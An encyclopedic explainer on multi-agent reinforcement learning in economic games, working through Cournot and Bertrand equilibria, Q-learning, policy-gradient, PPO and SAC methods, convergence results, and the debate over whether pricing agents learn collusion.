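# Multi-agent reinforcement learning in economic games

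## Market games, equilibria and how learning agents are trained

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the study of computer programs that learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each program, or agent, takes an action, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to earn more. In economic games the agents stand for firms, the actions are prices, quantities or orders, and the reward is profit. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) explains that the classical method of dynamic programming needs the environment's rules and rewards in advance, whereas reinforcement learning works from observed samples of what followed each action.

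Researchers disagree about how agents that pursue only their own profit end up behaving. When firms compete only once, game theory predicts a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no firm can earn more by changing only its own. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Cournot Games* (Shi and Zhang, 2020) proves that a standard training method leads firms to this equilibrium in one class of markets. But Emilio Calvano and colleagues reported in 2020 that learning agents in simulated price competition settled on prices well above the Nash price. They attributed this to a learned scheme of reward and punishment in which a firm that undercuts its rival sets off a price war. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) reproduces the high prices in 1,024 pairs of agents but rejects the punishment explanation. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*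 (Frick, 2026) reports that a more modern kind of agent learned punishments that made a one-round deviation unprofitable in 36% of cases.

Researchers also disagree about which benchmark to use when judging the agents' prices. When firms can react to their rivals' past actions, theory allows a wide range of equilibria, which may include high prices. Agents may also settle on high prices because they never tried a more profitable alternative, in which case the prices reflect the training procedure more than any strategy. Simulations of human managers need a different benchmark, since people have limited information and reasoning and may not play an equilibrium at all. Competition authorities care why prices are high, because sellers that retaliate against price cuts look like a cartel, whereas high prices without retaliation may be an accident of the software.

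### Four market games

In a Cournot game, each firm chooses how much to produce, and a single market price falls as total output rises. Shi and Zhang give the example of electricity, where generators choose how much power to supply, and total supply and demand determine the price.

In a Bertrand game the firms choose prices and buyers decide where to buy. If the goods are identical, every buyer goes to the cheaper seller, so firms with equal costs gain from undercutting each other until the price has fallen to cost. When goods are differentiated, a small price cut wins only some of the rival's customers. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) uses the common logit formula, under which market shares change smoothly with prices and buyers may buy nothing. In the version Calvano's group studied, a unit costs 1, the Nash price is about 1.473 and the price that maximises the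 firms' total profit is about 1.925.

It is easiest to see why those two prices differ when demand is linear, the case that *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026) studies. Suppose each seller's sales equal 1 minus its own price plus half the rival's price, and there are no costs. Two sellers that each maximise their own revenue end up charging 2/3, while two that maximise their joint revenue charge 1, because each then counts the customers its higher price sends to the other.

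In a supply-chain game, a retailer serves customers from stock and orders more from a wholesaler, the wholesaler orders from a factory, and goods arrive after a delay. Each firm pays for the stock it holds and for demand it cannot meet. In a related game, several retailers order from one supplier with limited capacity, and a retailer that expects rationing has a reason to order more than it needs.

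Producers in a cobweb game must commit to an output before they know the price, as a farmer does at sowing. Each bases its output on a price forecast, and total output then determines the actual price. If all producers expect last year's high price to return, they overproduce and the price drops. The benchmark is the rational-expectations price, which results when all producers forecast the price correctly on average.

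### A Cournot duopoly in numbers

Two firms produce the same good at no cost. The price is 2.4 minus 0.04 times their total output, so firm 1 earns

profit₁ = q₁ × (2.4 − 0.04 × (q₁ + q₂))

where q₁ and q₂ are the two quantities. Setting the derivative with respect to q₁ to zero gives firm 1's best reply, q₁ = 30 − q₂/2. Firm 2 has the mirror-image rule, and the two rules agree at only one point, 20 each. That is the Nash equilibrium. The price is 0.80 and each firm earns 16.

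A cartel that controlled both firms would produce 30 in total, 15 from each, and sell at 1.20, so each firm would earn 18. *Modelling Cournot Games as Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandits* (2022) calls this the collusive equilibrium, but "joint-profit benchmark" is a safer name because 15 each is not an equilibrium of the stage game (a single round of the market). If one firm produces 15, the other's best reply is 22.5. The price then falls to 0.90, and the firm producing 22.5 earns 20.25 while the other earns 13.5.

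The same paper defines a third reference point, the Walrasian outcome, in which firms ignore their own influence on the price. With no costs, they would expand output until the price reached zero.

| Outcome | Output of firms 1 and 2 | Price | Profit of firms 1 and 2 | Average profit index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 20 and 20 | 0.80 | 16 and 16 | 0 |
| Joint-profit benchmark | 15 and 15 | 1.20 | 18 and 18 | 1 |
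| Firm 1 replies best to 15 | 22.5 and 15 | 0.90 | 20.25 and 13.5 | 0.44 |
| Price-taking firms | 30 and 30 | 0 | 0 and 0 | −8 |

The last column gives the profit index, which puts results on a common scale. It is profit minus Nash profit, divided by the joint-profit benchmark minus Nash profit, which in this duopoly comes to (profit − 16) / 2. A price index does the same with prices but can give a different value. If both firms produce 17.5, halfway between the benchmarks, the price is 1.00 and the price index is 0.5, but each firm earns 17.5 and the profit index is 0.75. Profit is nearly flat around its maximum, so the profit index can be high even when firms are only roughly collusive. The profit index is also the same whether the firms produce 18 each or 12 each. Both give a profit of 17.28 and an index of 0.64, though in the second case the firms have cut output below the cartel's level.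 Averaging the index across firms can also hide unequal profits, as in the third row of the table, where the separate indices are 2.13 and −1.25.

The textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) gives a general way to check whether a set of policies is a Nash equilibrium. For each agent, the check holds the other agents' policies fixed, computes that agent's best response, and tests whether it earns more than the agent's current policy. At 15 each, either firm can gain 2.25 by switching, so the pair is not an equilibrium. In a game with many rounds, finding the best response is itself a single-agent learning problem.

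### What changes when the firms meet again

In a repeated game the firms play the stage game round after round and can let today's action depend on the past. They weigh a profit t rounds ahead by γ to the power t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and measures patience. Consider the rule that economists call grim trigger: produce 15 as long as both firms have done so, and 20 forever after any departure. A firm that keeps to the rule earns 18 a round. A firm that breaks it earns 20.25 once and 16 ever after. Keeping to it pays at least as well when

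18 ≥ 20.25 × (1 − γ) + 16 × γ

which holds for any γ of at least 9/17, or about 0.53. The threat is credible, because 20 each is an equilibrium of the stage game and neither firm would want to leave it.

In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) does this calculation for a prisoner's dilemma, a two-action game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. With the paper's payoffs, the threshold discount factor is one half. An experimenter who reports defection at a discount factor of 0.4 and cooperation at 0.6 has therefore measured the threshold, whatever the learning algorithm. Players must be more patient to sustain cooperation when the punishment is milder. Tit-for-tat, which copies the rival's last move and so punishes for only one round, supports cooperation in the same game only when the discount factor is at least two thirds.

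The folk theorem extends the argument far beyond these two rules. Garrido-Merchán states the version that Fudenberg and Maskin proved in 1986 for games with finitely many actions. It assumes that players see each other's actions, that they share a public random signal, and that the attainable payoffs do not all lie on a line or in another lower-dimensional set. For any attainable combination of average payoffs that gives every player strictly more than its minmax value (the lowest payoff to which the others can hold it), the repeated game has an equilibrium with exactly those payoffs if the players are patient enough. Players in this equilibrium would find it worthwhile to carry out their threats.

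In the Cournot duopoly, this allows almost any outcome. A firm that produces 60 pushes the price to zero no matter what the other does, so the minmax value is zero. With quantities on a suitable finite grid, sufficiently patient firms can sustain 18 each, 16 each, a low-profit 5 each, or 30 for one and 4 for the other. A report that two agents "reached an equilibrium" of the repeated game is therefore not very informative unless it also explains which equilibrium they reached and why.

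The set shrinks further if the experimenter gives the agents no memory of past rounds or lets them know which round is last. Garrido-Merchán points out that policies that ignore the past can sustain only an equilibrium of the stage game in each round. A memory of one round is enough for tit-for-tat. If the stage game has a single equilibrium, firms that know which round is last will play that equilibrium in it. They then can't threaten to punish each other for what they do in the round before, so they play the equilibrium there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

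### Q-learning

Q-learning is the rule behind the results of Calvano's group. The agent keeps a table with one entry for every combination of state and action. The state is whatever the agent observes, for example the quantities both firms chose last round. The entry Q(s, a) estimates the total discounted profit from taking action a in state s and choosing the best-looking action from then on. After every round the agent changes a single entry:

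Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the profit just earned, s′ is the new state, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and the learning rate α sets how far the entry moves. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, following Calvano's group, use α = 0.15 and γ = 0.95. Suppose the two Cournot firms produced 15 and 20 last round and both now produce 20. The first firm earns 16. Its best entry for the new state is 320, the discounted value of earning 16 a round forever, and its entry for the move it just made is 300. The bracket equals 16 + 304 − 300 = 20, so the entry for that move rises by 0.15 × 20 = 3 to 303.

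An agent that always picked the highest entry would never learn about the others, so with some probability it picks at random. In the pricing experiments, this probability shrinks towards zero as training proceeds. The procedure is slow. With 15 possible prices per firm and a memory of one round, the table has 225 states and 3,375 entries. Frick calculates that visiting each entry 20 times on average would take 67,500 rounds of purely random pricing. No agent could learn to collude during those rounds, because a rival that prices at random cannot punish anyone. In practice, convergence took about a million rounds. The agent also cannot apply what it learns about one price to the next one up, because the table treats every price as unrelated to the others.

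### Policy gradients, step by step

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. A firm that chooses quantities usually has a Gaussian policy, which draws its quantity from a normal distribution with mean θ and standard deviation σ. Shi and Zhang analyse the simplest case, in which the firm observes only its own reward, has no memory, and learns only θ. Any negative draw counts as zero output.

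For each update, the firm draws a batch of quantities, sells each one and observes the profit. For each quantity a, it computes the score, the derivative of the log-probability of a with respect to θ, which for a bell curve is (a − θ)/σ². Moving θ in the direction of the score makes a more likely. The firm multiplies each score by the corresponding profit, averages the results over the batch, and moves θ a small step in the direction of that average. The average estimates the slope of expected profit without requiring the firm to know the demand curve.

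At the joint-profit benchmark, the rival's output is fixed at 15, θ = 15 and σ = 1. A draw of 16 earns 18.56 and has a score of +1, while a draw of 14 earns 17.36 and has a score of −1. The products are +18.56 and −17.36, and their average is +0.60, the slope of profit at that point, so the firm raises its output. If the rival does the same, both outputs drift towards 20, where draws of 19 and 21 each earn 15.96 and the products cancel. This arithmetic is the intuition behind Shi and Zhang's convergence proof. It depends on the firm having no memory, because the firm then learns that 16 earns more than 15 in the current period but cannot learn that its rival might respond later.

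The average was correct, but the individual terms were +18.56 and −17.36, so an unlucky batch would have moved θ in the wrong direction. Subtracting a baseline from the profit removes much of this variation. With a baseline of 18, the two terms become +0.56 and +0.64, so both draws move θ in the correct direction and the average is still 0.60. Albrecht and colleagues show that a baseline that does not depend on the action never changes the expected gradient.

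When a policy reacts to the past, a neural network takes the recent prices or quantities as input and returns the mean of the bell curve. Today's action then also affects later rounds. REINFORCE, the oldest method of the family, plays a whole episode and weights each score by all the discounted profit that followed the action. These totals are noisy because they depend on every later draw by every firm. Actor-critic methods therefore train a second network, the critic, to estimate the value V(s) of each state. They replace the total with the advantage, r + γV(s′) − V(s), which measures how much better the action did than the policy usually does from that state. This makes the gradient estimate less noisy, but biased as long as the critic is wrong.

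### PPO and SAC

The policy-gradient formula holds only for data that the current policy produced. After one update the batch is out of date, strictly speaking, and an agent that keeps training on it can wreck its own policy. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, proposed PPO as a cheap remedy. For each sampled action PPO tracks the ratio ρ between its probability under the new policy and under the one that collected the data, and it maximises the average of

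min( ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

where A is the advantage and ε is often 0.2. The clip function replaces any ratio below 0.8 with 0.8 and any ratio above 1.2 with 1.2. If an action did well, making it more than 1.2 times as likely brings no further gain in the objective. If it did badly, the gain stops once its probability has fallen to 0.8 of the old value. The minimum makes this one-sided, so a change that makes the objective worse still counts in full.

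In the duopoly example, the draw of 16 stops affecting the update once the mean has risen from 15 to about 15.20, and the draw of 14 stops at almost the same point. The firm must then collect fresh data, so its next update reflects its rival's current behaviour. Clipping removes the incentive to move the mean further but sets no hard limit. Schulman and colleagues tested it on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. Clipping at 0.2 scored 0.82. The same objective without any restraint scored −0.39, worse than the random policy, because it performed very badly on one task.

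SAC, described in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018), differs from this in two ways. First, it stores past experience in a buffer and trains on it repeatedly. This reuse isn't valid under the plain policy-gradient formula, but SAC makes it possible with a critic that estimates the value of each action in each state. Second, it adds a bonus for randomness to the reward, so the agent maximises expected profit plus a temperature times the entropy of its policy. Entropy measures how spread out the policy's choices are. Each update moves the policy towards one in which an action's probability is proportional to the exponential of its estimated value divided by the temperature.

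The bonus can lower the profits that economists measure. Suppose a memoryless SAC firm faces a rival that produces 20 on average. Its optimal policy is a bell curve centred on 20, the Nash quantity, with a variance of 12.5 times the temperature. At a temperature of 2, the standard deviation is 5. If both firms behave like this, each earns about 15 on average and the profit index is −0.5, even though both are centred on the equilibrium. An evaluator who turned off the randomness and played the mean would record an index of 0. Haarnoja and colleagues note that rescaling the reward leaves the optimal policy of ordinary reinforcement learning unchanged but alters that of SAC unless the temperature changes with it, so a firm trained on profits in cents can behave differently from one trained on profits in dollars. Their later version tunes the temperature automatically to reach a target level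 of entropy.

Frick applied SAC to the Bertrand duopoly because it handles continuous prices and generalises from one price to nearby prices. Frick also dropped the discount factor and had the agents maximise average profit per round. If a round lasts half an hour, a discount factor of 0.99 makes a profit one year away worth about 10⁻⁷⁷ of the same profit today, and no real firm discounts future profits that heavily.

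### When the rival is learning too

Most of this research uses independent learning, in which each agent runs its own copy of a single-agent method and treats the other firms as part of the environment. Garrido-Merchán explains that this is legitimate when the rivals' policies are frozen, because the agent then faces an ordinary decision problem with fixed rules and the theory of single-agent learning applies. If the rivals are also learning, the rules change as the agent learns, which researchers call non-stationarity.

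The duopoly shows this on a small scale. A firm's best reply to a rival producing 15 is to produce 22.5. If both firms make that move, each now faces a rival at 22.5, so the best reply becomes 18.75, and after that 20.625. The adjustments shrink because a firm's best reply changes by only half as much as its rival's quantity. Nothing guarantees this in other games, and Albrecht and colleagues observe that every known convergence proof covers a restricted class of games and usually a specific algorithm. Stored experience adds another difficulty. A SAC agent that produced 20 while its rival produced 15 has a profit of 20 in its buffer. Now that the rival produces 20, the same output earns 16, and the critic overrates it until newer data outweigh the old.

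The drift need not end in equilibrium or lower profits. If the two Cournot firms can produce only 15 or 20 units, their game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each earns 18 if both produce 15 and 16 if both produce 20. If only one produces 20, it earns 20 and the other earns 15. Albrecht and colleagues report an analysis by Wunder, Littman and Babes of Q-learning with infinitesimally small steps in games of this type. Under some conditions the agents behave chaotically and never settle, and their average reward exceeds that of the only Nash equilibrium, even though agents in that model remember no past moves and so cannot punish one another.

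## The view that independent learners reach the one-shot equilibrium

On this view, firms that learn independently end up competing. Each firm changes its output as long as doing so raises its profit, so learning can stop only at the one-shot equilibrium, where no firm gains from a further change. This argument is incomplete because it doesn't establish that learning ever reaches the equilibrium. Shi and Zhang show that it does in Cournot markets.

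### The theorem

The theorem covers firms that have no memory and learn only their mean output, θ. Shi and Zhang assume that the price falls at least as steeply at high total output as at low, that costs rise with output, that marginal cost never falls, and that a first unit would sell for more than it costs to make. The market then has exactly one Nash equilibrium. If demand is linear, or if there are only two firms, policy-gradient learning converges to that equilibrium exponentially fast. The firms may have different costs and randomise in different ways, as long as the noise has a single peak at the mean and can take any value.

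Strictly speaking, this is the equilibrium of a game in which everyone's output is noisy. The difference hardly matters in the duopoly where the price is 2.4 minus 0.04 times total output. Noise with variance σ² lowers a firm's expected profit by 0.04σ² whatever mean output the firm chooses, so the equilibrium mean is still 20.

Firm 1's gradient in this duopoly is

2.4 − 0.08 × q₁ − 0.04 × q₂

and firm 2's is the mirror image. Suppose each firm changes its output by 5 times its gradient at every update. Firm 1 starts at 25 and firm 2 at 5, so the total is the cartel's 30. Firm 1's gradient is 0.2 and firm 2's is 1.0, so the first update adds 1 unit to firm 1's output and 5 units to firm 2's.

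| Update | Firm 1 | Firm 2 | Total | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 25.0 | 5.0 | 30.0 | 1.20 |
| 1 | 26.0 | 10.0 | 36.0 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 25.6 | 12.8 | 38.4 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 24.8 | 14.6 | 39.4 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 24.0 | 15.8 | 39.7 | 0.81 |

The price settles well before the individual outputs do. Adding the two gradients shows that the gap between total output and 40 closes at a rate of 0.12, while subtracting them shows that the gap between the firms' outputs closes at a rate of only 0.04. With a step of 5, each update leaves 40% of the first gap and 80% of the second. After four updates the price is almost at its Nash level of 0.80, but firm 1 still sells 50% more than firm 2, so an experimenter who tracked only the price would declare convergence too early.

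It is easy to see why learning can't go round in circles here. Both gradients are slopes of a single function, 2.4(q₁ + q₂) − 0.04(q₁² + q₁q₂ + q₂²), which peaks at 20 each. The two firms have conflicting interests, but with small steps both are climbing the same hill. (The hill isn't their joint profit, which peaks at a total of 30.)

### How the proof works

Most games have no such common hill, so Shi and Zhang use a more general argument. They collect the second derivatives of the firms' expected profits in a matrix G, whose row i records how firm i's gradient changes with one more unit from each firm. In the duopoly, the entries are −0.08 for a firm's own output and −0.04 for its rival's. Rosen showed in 1965 that if G plus its transpose is negative definite everywhere, the equilibrium is unique and gradient learning approaches it exponentially fast from any starting point. Under this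 condition, the firms' gradients on balance push them back toward equilibrium, so their squared distance from it always falls.

With linear demand of slope b and constant marginal costs, G has −2b on the diagonal and −b elsewhere. Its eigenvalues are −b, for output changes that leave the total fixed, and −(n + 1)b, for equal changes by all n firms. Both are negative, so Rosen's condition holds for any number of firms.

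When demand is curved, G is no longer symmetric and Rosen's condition may not hold. For two firms, Shi and Zhang instead use diagonal dominance, which means that a firm's gradient responds more to its own output than to its rival's. For the firm further from equilibrium, the effect of its own output therefore outweighs the effect of its rival's, so the larger of the two firms' gaps from equilibrium must shrink. This argument fails with three firms, because two rivals together can affect a firm's gradient as much as its own output does. However, Shi and Zhang's simulations of three firms with a quadratic price function also converged, so the theorem's conditions are probably stricter than necessary.

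One step in the proof is weak. Neither output nor price can go below zero, so a firm's profit has kinks where those limits bind. Shi and Zhang take second derivatives away from the kinks and then average over the noise, reasoning that a draw lands exactly on a kink with probability zero. But averaging over a kink adds curvature. For example, max(x, 0) has a second derivative of zero on either side of its kink, yet the average of max(θ + noise, 0) curves upward in θ. This does no harm near the equilibrium if the noise is small, because draws almost never reach a kink. However, it weakens the claim of fast convergence from every starting point. A firm with a mean of −5 and a standard deviation of 1 produces nothing in almost every draw, so it earns nothing and learns almost nothing about which way to move.

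The theorem also assumes that learners follow the exact expected gradient. Real agents estimate it from samples, so with a constant step size they fluctuate around the equilibrium. Shi and Zhang's simulations used sampled profits, and the firms' mean outputs settled at the equilibrium in all four markets that met the theorem's conditions. In one, three firms with marginal costs of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 learned to produce 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

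### When firms jump to their best reply

If the two firms in the duopoly used a step of 12.5 instead of 5, each update would take firm 1 exactly to its best reply to firm 2's last output, 30 − q₂/2. Repeated best replies are thus gradient learning with a large step, and the size of the step matters a great deal.

Theocharis showed in 1960 that with linear demand and constant marginal costs, repeated best replies converge for two firms, oscillate forever for three and diverge for four or more. Cánovas, Puu and Ruiz, in *The Cournot-Theocharis Problem Reconsidered*, derive the result by following total output. With n firms, each round multiplies total output's distance from equilibrium by −(n − 1)/2, which is −0.5 for two firms, −1 for three and −1.5 for four. In the example market, three firms have an equilibrium of 15 each. If all three produce 16, their best replies are 14, then 16 again.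 Four firms have an equilibrium of 12 each. If all four start at 13, they next produce 10.5, then 14.25, then 8.6.

The swings can't grow forever, because output can't be negative. The four firms end up alternating between producing nothing and producing 30 each, the monopoly quantity. Cánovas and colleagues prove that for five or more firms with equal costs, every starting point leads to this cycle unless total output starts at its equilibrium value. They also point out that the Swedish economist Palander had published a more general form of the stability argument in 1939. In that form, the equilibrium is stable if the number of rivals times the absolute slope of a firm's best reply is below one.

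Smaller steps remove the problem. With a step of 5, four firms at 13 each have a gradient of −0.2 and reach 12 in one update. Economists noticed this soon after Theocharis's paper. *Theocharis Problem Reconsidered in Differentiated Oligopoly* (Matsumoto and Szidarovszky, 2014) recounts that Fisher restored stability in 1961 with small adjustments or rising marginal costs, and that McManus and Quandt, and later Hahn, did so by letting firms adjust continuously. But in the example market, a fixed step of 5 works only for up to eight firms, and nine firms oscillate forever. An experimenter who adds sellers without lowering the learning rate could mistake the oscillation for a change in how the sellers compete.

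Product differentiation also aids stability, because each firm then reacts less to its rivals. In Matsumoto and Szidarovszky's model, γ measures how closely goods substitute for each other, with 1 meaning identical goods. Repeated best replies by n firms are stable when γ is below 2/(n − 1), which is two thirds for four firms and 0.4 for six. Stability also depends on how the other firms behave. *On the stability of the Cournot equilibrium* (2011) considers markets where some firms use best replies and others play the Nash quantity or are fully rational, and Theocharis's three-firm threshold becomes a special case.

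These examples all have a unique equilibrium, and the firms always adjust toward higher profit. Whether they reach the equilibrium depends on how far they move at each step, so the claim that "self-interested learners reach Nash" is incomplete unless it specifies the learning rule.

### What gradient learners do in other games

Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025), in *Agentic Markets*, survey gradient learning in games generally and find that it can converge, cycle or become chaotic. They cite research suggesting that chaos may be the norm in complicated games with many players.

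Their main safeguard against cycles and chaos is strict monotonicity, which is closely related to Rosen's condition. Take any two combinations of actions x and y, and let F be the list of all players' gradients. The game is strictly monotone if

(F(x) − F(y)) · (x − y) < 0

whenever x and y differ. In economic terms, when firms' actions change, their marginal profits on balance move the other way. A strictly monotone game has at most one equilibrium, and suitable gradient methods converge to it. For the simple method of repeated steps of fixed size, Bichler and colleagues prove convergence under a stronger condition, in which the left-hand side is at most −α times the squared distance between x and y. The step must also be smaller than 2α/L², where L limits how quickly the gradients can change. In the duopoly α is 0.04 and L is 0.12, so the formula guarantees convergence for steps up to about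 5.6. The true limit is 16.7, so the bound is cautious.

Plain monotonicity, which requires the left-hand side to be at most zero rather than below zero, is not enough to ensure that learning converges. In matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, the left-hand side is zero everywhere, and learners that start close to the equilibrium spiral away from it. But failing the test doesn't prove that learning will cycle. Bichler and colleagues also construct a game in which the distance to equilibrium sometimes grows but learning still converges.

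The guarantee also depends on how the experimenter codes the market. A Cournot duopoly with continuous quantities passes the strong test. When Bichler and colleagues restrict the quantities in such a market to multiples of one seventh, it has three equilibria instead of one, and in each of them at least one firm has another choice that pays equally well, so the guarantee no longer applies. Similarly, if firms in the 20–20 duopoly can produce only whole units, producing 19 and 21 also becomes an equilibrium. The equilibria are close together, so learning may still end up near them, but the standard theorems no longer prove it. This matters for tabular Q-learning, which always needs a grid of quantities.

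A worse failure appears when actions respond to a changing state, such as a price or a stock level. *Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games* (Mazumdar, Ratliff and colleagues, 2019) studies games in which the state changes linearly with the players' actions, costs are quadratic, and each player learns a linear rule for responding to the state. The paper proves that gradient learning can come to rest only at a Nash equilibrium. But the equilibrium can be a saddle point, which attracts learners from some directions and repels them in others, so learners that start at random near it will almost surely not converge to it.

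To see how common this is, Mazumdar and colleagues generated 1,000 random two-player games for each of many parameter settings. Depending on the setting, between 0% and 25% of the games had an equilibrium that gradient learning avoids. In two of these games they started the players close to the equilibrium, and the players drifted away into a permanent cycle. Even their average behaviour over time differed from the equilibrium. Unlike Theocharis's oscillations, such cycles can persist however small the steps are. The random games don't represent real markets, so the 25% is a poor guide to how often firms would cycle. But the result shows that Shi and Zhang's theorem doesn't extend to every market with a changing state.

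### Markets with sticky prices

Chu, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Learning under Opponent Unawareness in Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Games*, obtain a positive result for games of this kind. Their main application is a Cournot market in which the price adjusts slowly:

next price = s × current price + (1 − s) × (a − b × total output) + noise

The stickiness s lies between 0 and 1. Each firm sees the price and its own output, but it doesn't know the demand curve and may not know that it has rivals.

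Each firm acts as if it were alone in the market and, rather than using policy gradients, fits a linear forecast of the next price to its recent data. It then works out the most profitable linear rule for setting output from the current price, and follows that rule with some random variation until the next update. The forecast works even though it leaves out the rivals, because their output also depends on the price and the fitted coefficients absorb the effect of that output. Each firm therefore computes a noisy best reply to its rivals without ever observing them.

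Chu and colleagues assume that a round of exact best replies always shrinks the distance to equilibrium by at least a fixed proportion. They also assume that the price stays stable under every rule the firms may choose, along with some technical conditions. Under these assumptions, the firms' rules converge with probability one to the equilibrium that fully informed firms would play with rules of this kind. In simulated duopolies, the error shrank roughly in proportion to t^(−1/4), as the theory predicts. This is slow, because halving the error takes 16 times as many periods. The simulations ran for about 720 million periods, or nearly 1,400 years if a period lasts one minute.

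With the demand and costs used in the simulations, the average price in this equilibrium is 48.82 with low stickiness and 48.02 with high stickiness, slightly below the one-shot price of about 48.95. Firms compete a little harder when prices are sticky because extra output today lowers tomorrow's price, and rivals respond to the lower price by producing less.

Chu and colleagues tested a four-firm market with an unstable equilibrium, and all 200 runs oscillated between two sets of rules, each the best reply to the other. Palander's criterion explains this because, if we ignore stickiness, each firm cuts its output by 0.4 for each extra unit its rivals produce, and multiplying that by three rivals gives 1.2, which is above the criterion's threshold of one. In another market, which violated the assumption about price stability, the price exploded in 52% of runs and the firms reached equilibrium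 in the rest.

Publishing the market's total output sped up learning, because each firm could then estimate the demand curve and its rivals' behaviour separately, and learn from everyone's random variation as well as its own. In the high-stickiness duopoly, the firms came within 1% of the equilibrium rules about six times faster. Publication also reduced the losses during learning, when both firms earned less than their equilibrium profits and total surplus (the combined gain of firms and consumers) was lower. A regulator might still hesitate, because the figures could help sellers with memory detect a rival that departs from a collusive arrangement.

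### Learners without memory cannot make threats

Critics can object that Shi and Zhang's agents could not have colluded, because they had no memory and so could not punish a rival. The theorem therefore doesn't show what agents with memory would do.

A better proof would not be enough to extend the theorem to agents with memory. Rosen's condition implies that there is only one equilibrium. If firms are patient and their policies can express rules like grim trigger, the repeated game has many equilibria, so the condition must fail.

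Shi and Zhang defend their assumption on practical grounds. In energy markets, for example, full feedback may be impractical, or the rules may forbid it because of concerns about privacy and market power. This answers only part of the objection, because a firm that knows its own output and profit can work out the price and, if demand is stable, its rivals' total output. This is enough information for the firm to punish overproduction if its designer gives it a memory.

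Sticky prices offer a partial test, because the current price reflects past output. A firm punishing overproduction would produce more after seeing a low price, but the firms in Chu and colleagues' simulations learn to produce less in that case. This is weak evidence about agents that can learn any response, because the simulated firms can learn only linear rules and the theorem assumes conditions that allow only one equilibrium.

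Memory makes threats possible, but it doesn't ensure that agents learn them. Playing the one-shot equilibrium in every round remains an equilibrium of the repeated game, no matter how much the firms remember, and some simulations with PPO end near it. The theorem also gives researchers a control. If memoryless agents with a different learning rule settle on high prices in the same kind of market, threats cannot explain those prices.

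## The view that learning agents discover and enforce collusion

Economists who hold this view define collusion narrowly. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, follow the economist Joseph Harrington in requiring both high prices and a scheme of reward and punishment that makes it worthwhile for each firm to keep its price high. They claim that agents can learn this scheme by trial and error, without being told to collude and with no means of communicating.

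The definition matters in practice. An owner is likely to replace software that prices high only because it never learned that undercutting is profitable. But if two programs have each found the best reply to the other, neither owner has a reason to change anything. Prices alone don't distinguish these cases. In 2008 Waltman and Kaymak found that Q-learning firms in a repeated Cournot market produced less than the Nash quantity. Output fell even further when the firms were short-sighted and had no memory, so fear of punishment could not have kept it low.

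### The Q-learning experiment

Calvano and colleagues therefore looked at the strategies as well as the prices. Two firms play the logit Bertrand game introduced earlier, with a Nash price of about 1.47 and a joint-profit price of about 1.92, and each firm remembers only the previous round. They choose from 15 evenly spaced prices, ranging from slightly below the Nash price to slightly above the joint-profit price. Exploration fades slowly in the main experiment, where a firm still picks its price at random 67% of the time after 100,000 rounds and 2% of the time after a million. Random picks alone update each entry of the table about 20 times.

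A session counted as converged once neither firm's best-rated price had changed in any of the 225 states for 100,000 rounds. Nearly all sessions converged, taking from 400,000 to several million rounds depending on how much the firms explored.

Over 1,000 sessions, the average profit index was 0.85. It stayed between 0.7 and 0.9 when the group varied the learning rate and the speed at which exploration fades, so the result doesn't depend on one particular setting. The two firms settled on the same constant price in 28% of sessions and on different constant prices in 37%. In the rest, they cycled, usually between two pairs of prices.

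The group also computed each firm's exact best reply to its rival's final strategy. In about half the sessions, both firms were playing best replies at the prices they reached, and on average a firm gave up only 0.2% of its discounted profit by not switching to the best reply. The average loss rose to 1.8% in situations that normal play never produces. The firms very rarely played best replies in every state, which is the strict test of a credible threat.

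Two controls support the collusion reading. When the firms had no memory and so couldn't punish, the profit index was only slightly above the level of about 0.12 that results from rounding the Nash price up to the next price on the grid. When Calvano and colleagues instead lowered the discount factor to 0.35, the index fell to 0.16. This fits the theory, because grim trigger can sustain the joint-profit price in this market only if the discount factor is at least about 0.4. However, the index rose a little when they lowered the discount factor further. They suspect that a lower discount factor also makes the table change faster and so disrupts learning. If so, part of the apparent effect of patience comes from the learning procedure.

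### What happens after a forced price cut

The best-known evidence is a forced-deviation test. The group took trained pairs, made one firm charge the price that would earn it the most in a single round given the rival's current price, and then let both firms follow their learned strategies. The table shows one common case, in which both firms had settled at 1.78. The profits come from the demand formula.

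| Round | Firm that cuts | Rival | Profit of the firm that cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 1.78 | 1.78 | 0.32 |
| Forced cut | 1.60 | 1.78 | 0.35 |
| Next round | about 1.54 | about 1.54 | about 0.25 |

The cut earns the firm an extra 0.03 for one round. The rival then lowers its price by about 13%, and the firm's profit drops 0.07 below its starting level, so a single round of retaliation makes the cut unprofitable. Prices usually take five to seven rounds to recover. Across all sessions, the forced cut lowered the firm's discounted profit in more than 95% of cases.

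The agents never learned grim trigger. That makes sense, because a firm that experiments at random will sooner or later undercut its rival, and a permanent punishment would then trap both firms at low prices. The learned strategies almost always led back to the original prices, even after both firms had deviated at once.

Calvano and colleagues point to small forced price cuts as evidence that the firms punish deviations, rather than prices simply drifting back after a disturbance. After these cuts, both firms went on to price below the level of the cut itself, which a gradual return would not produce. Punishment was also harsher at the settings where profits were higher, with a correlation of 0.76.

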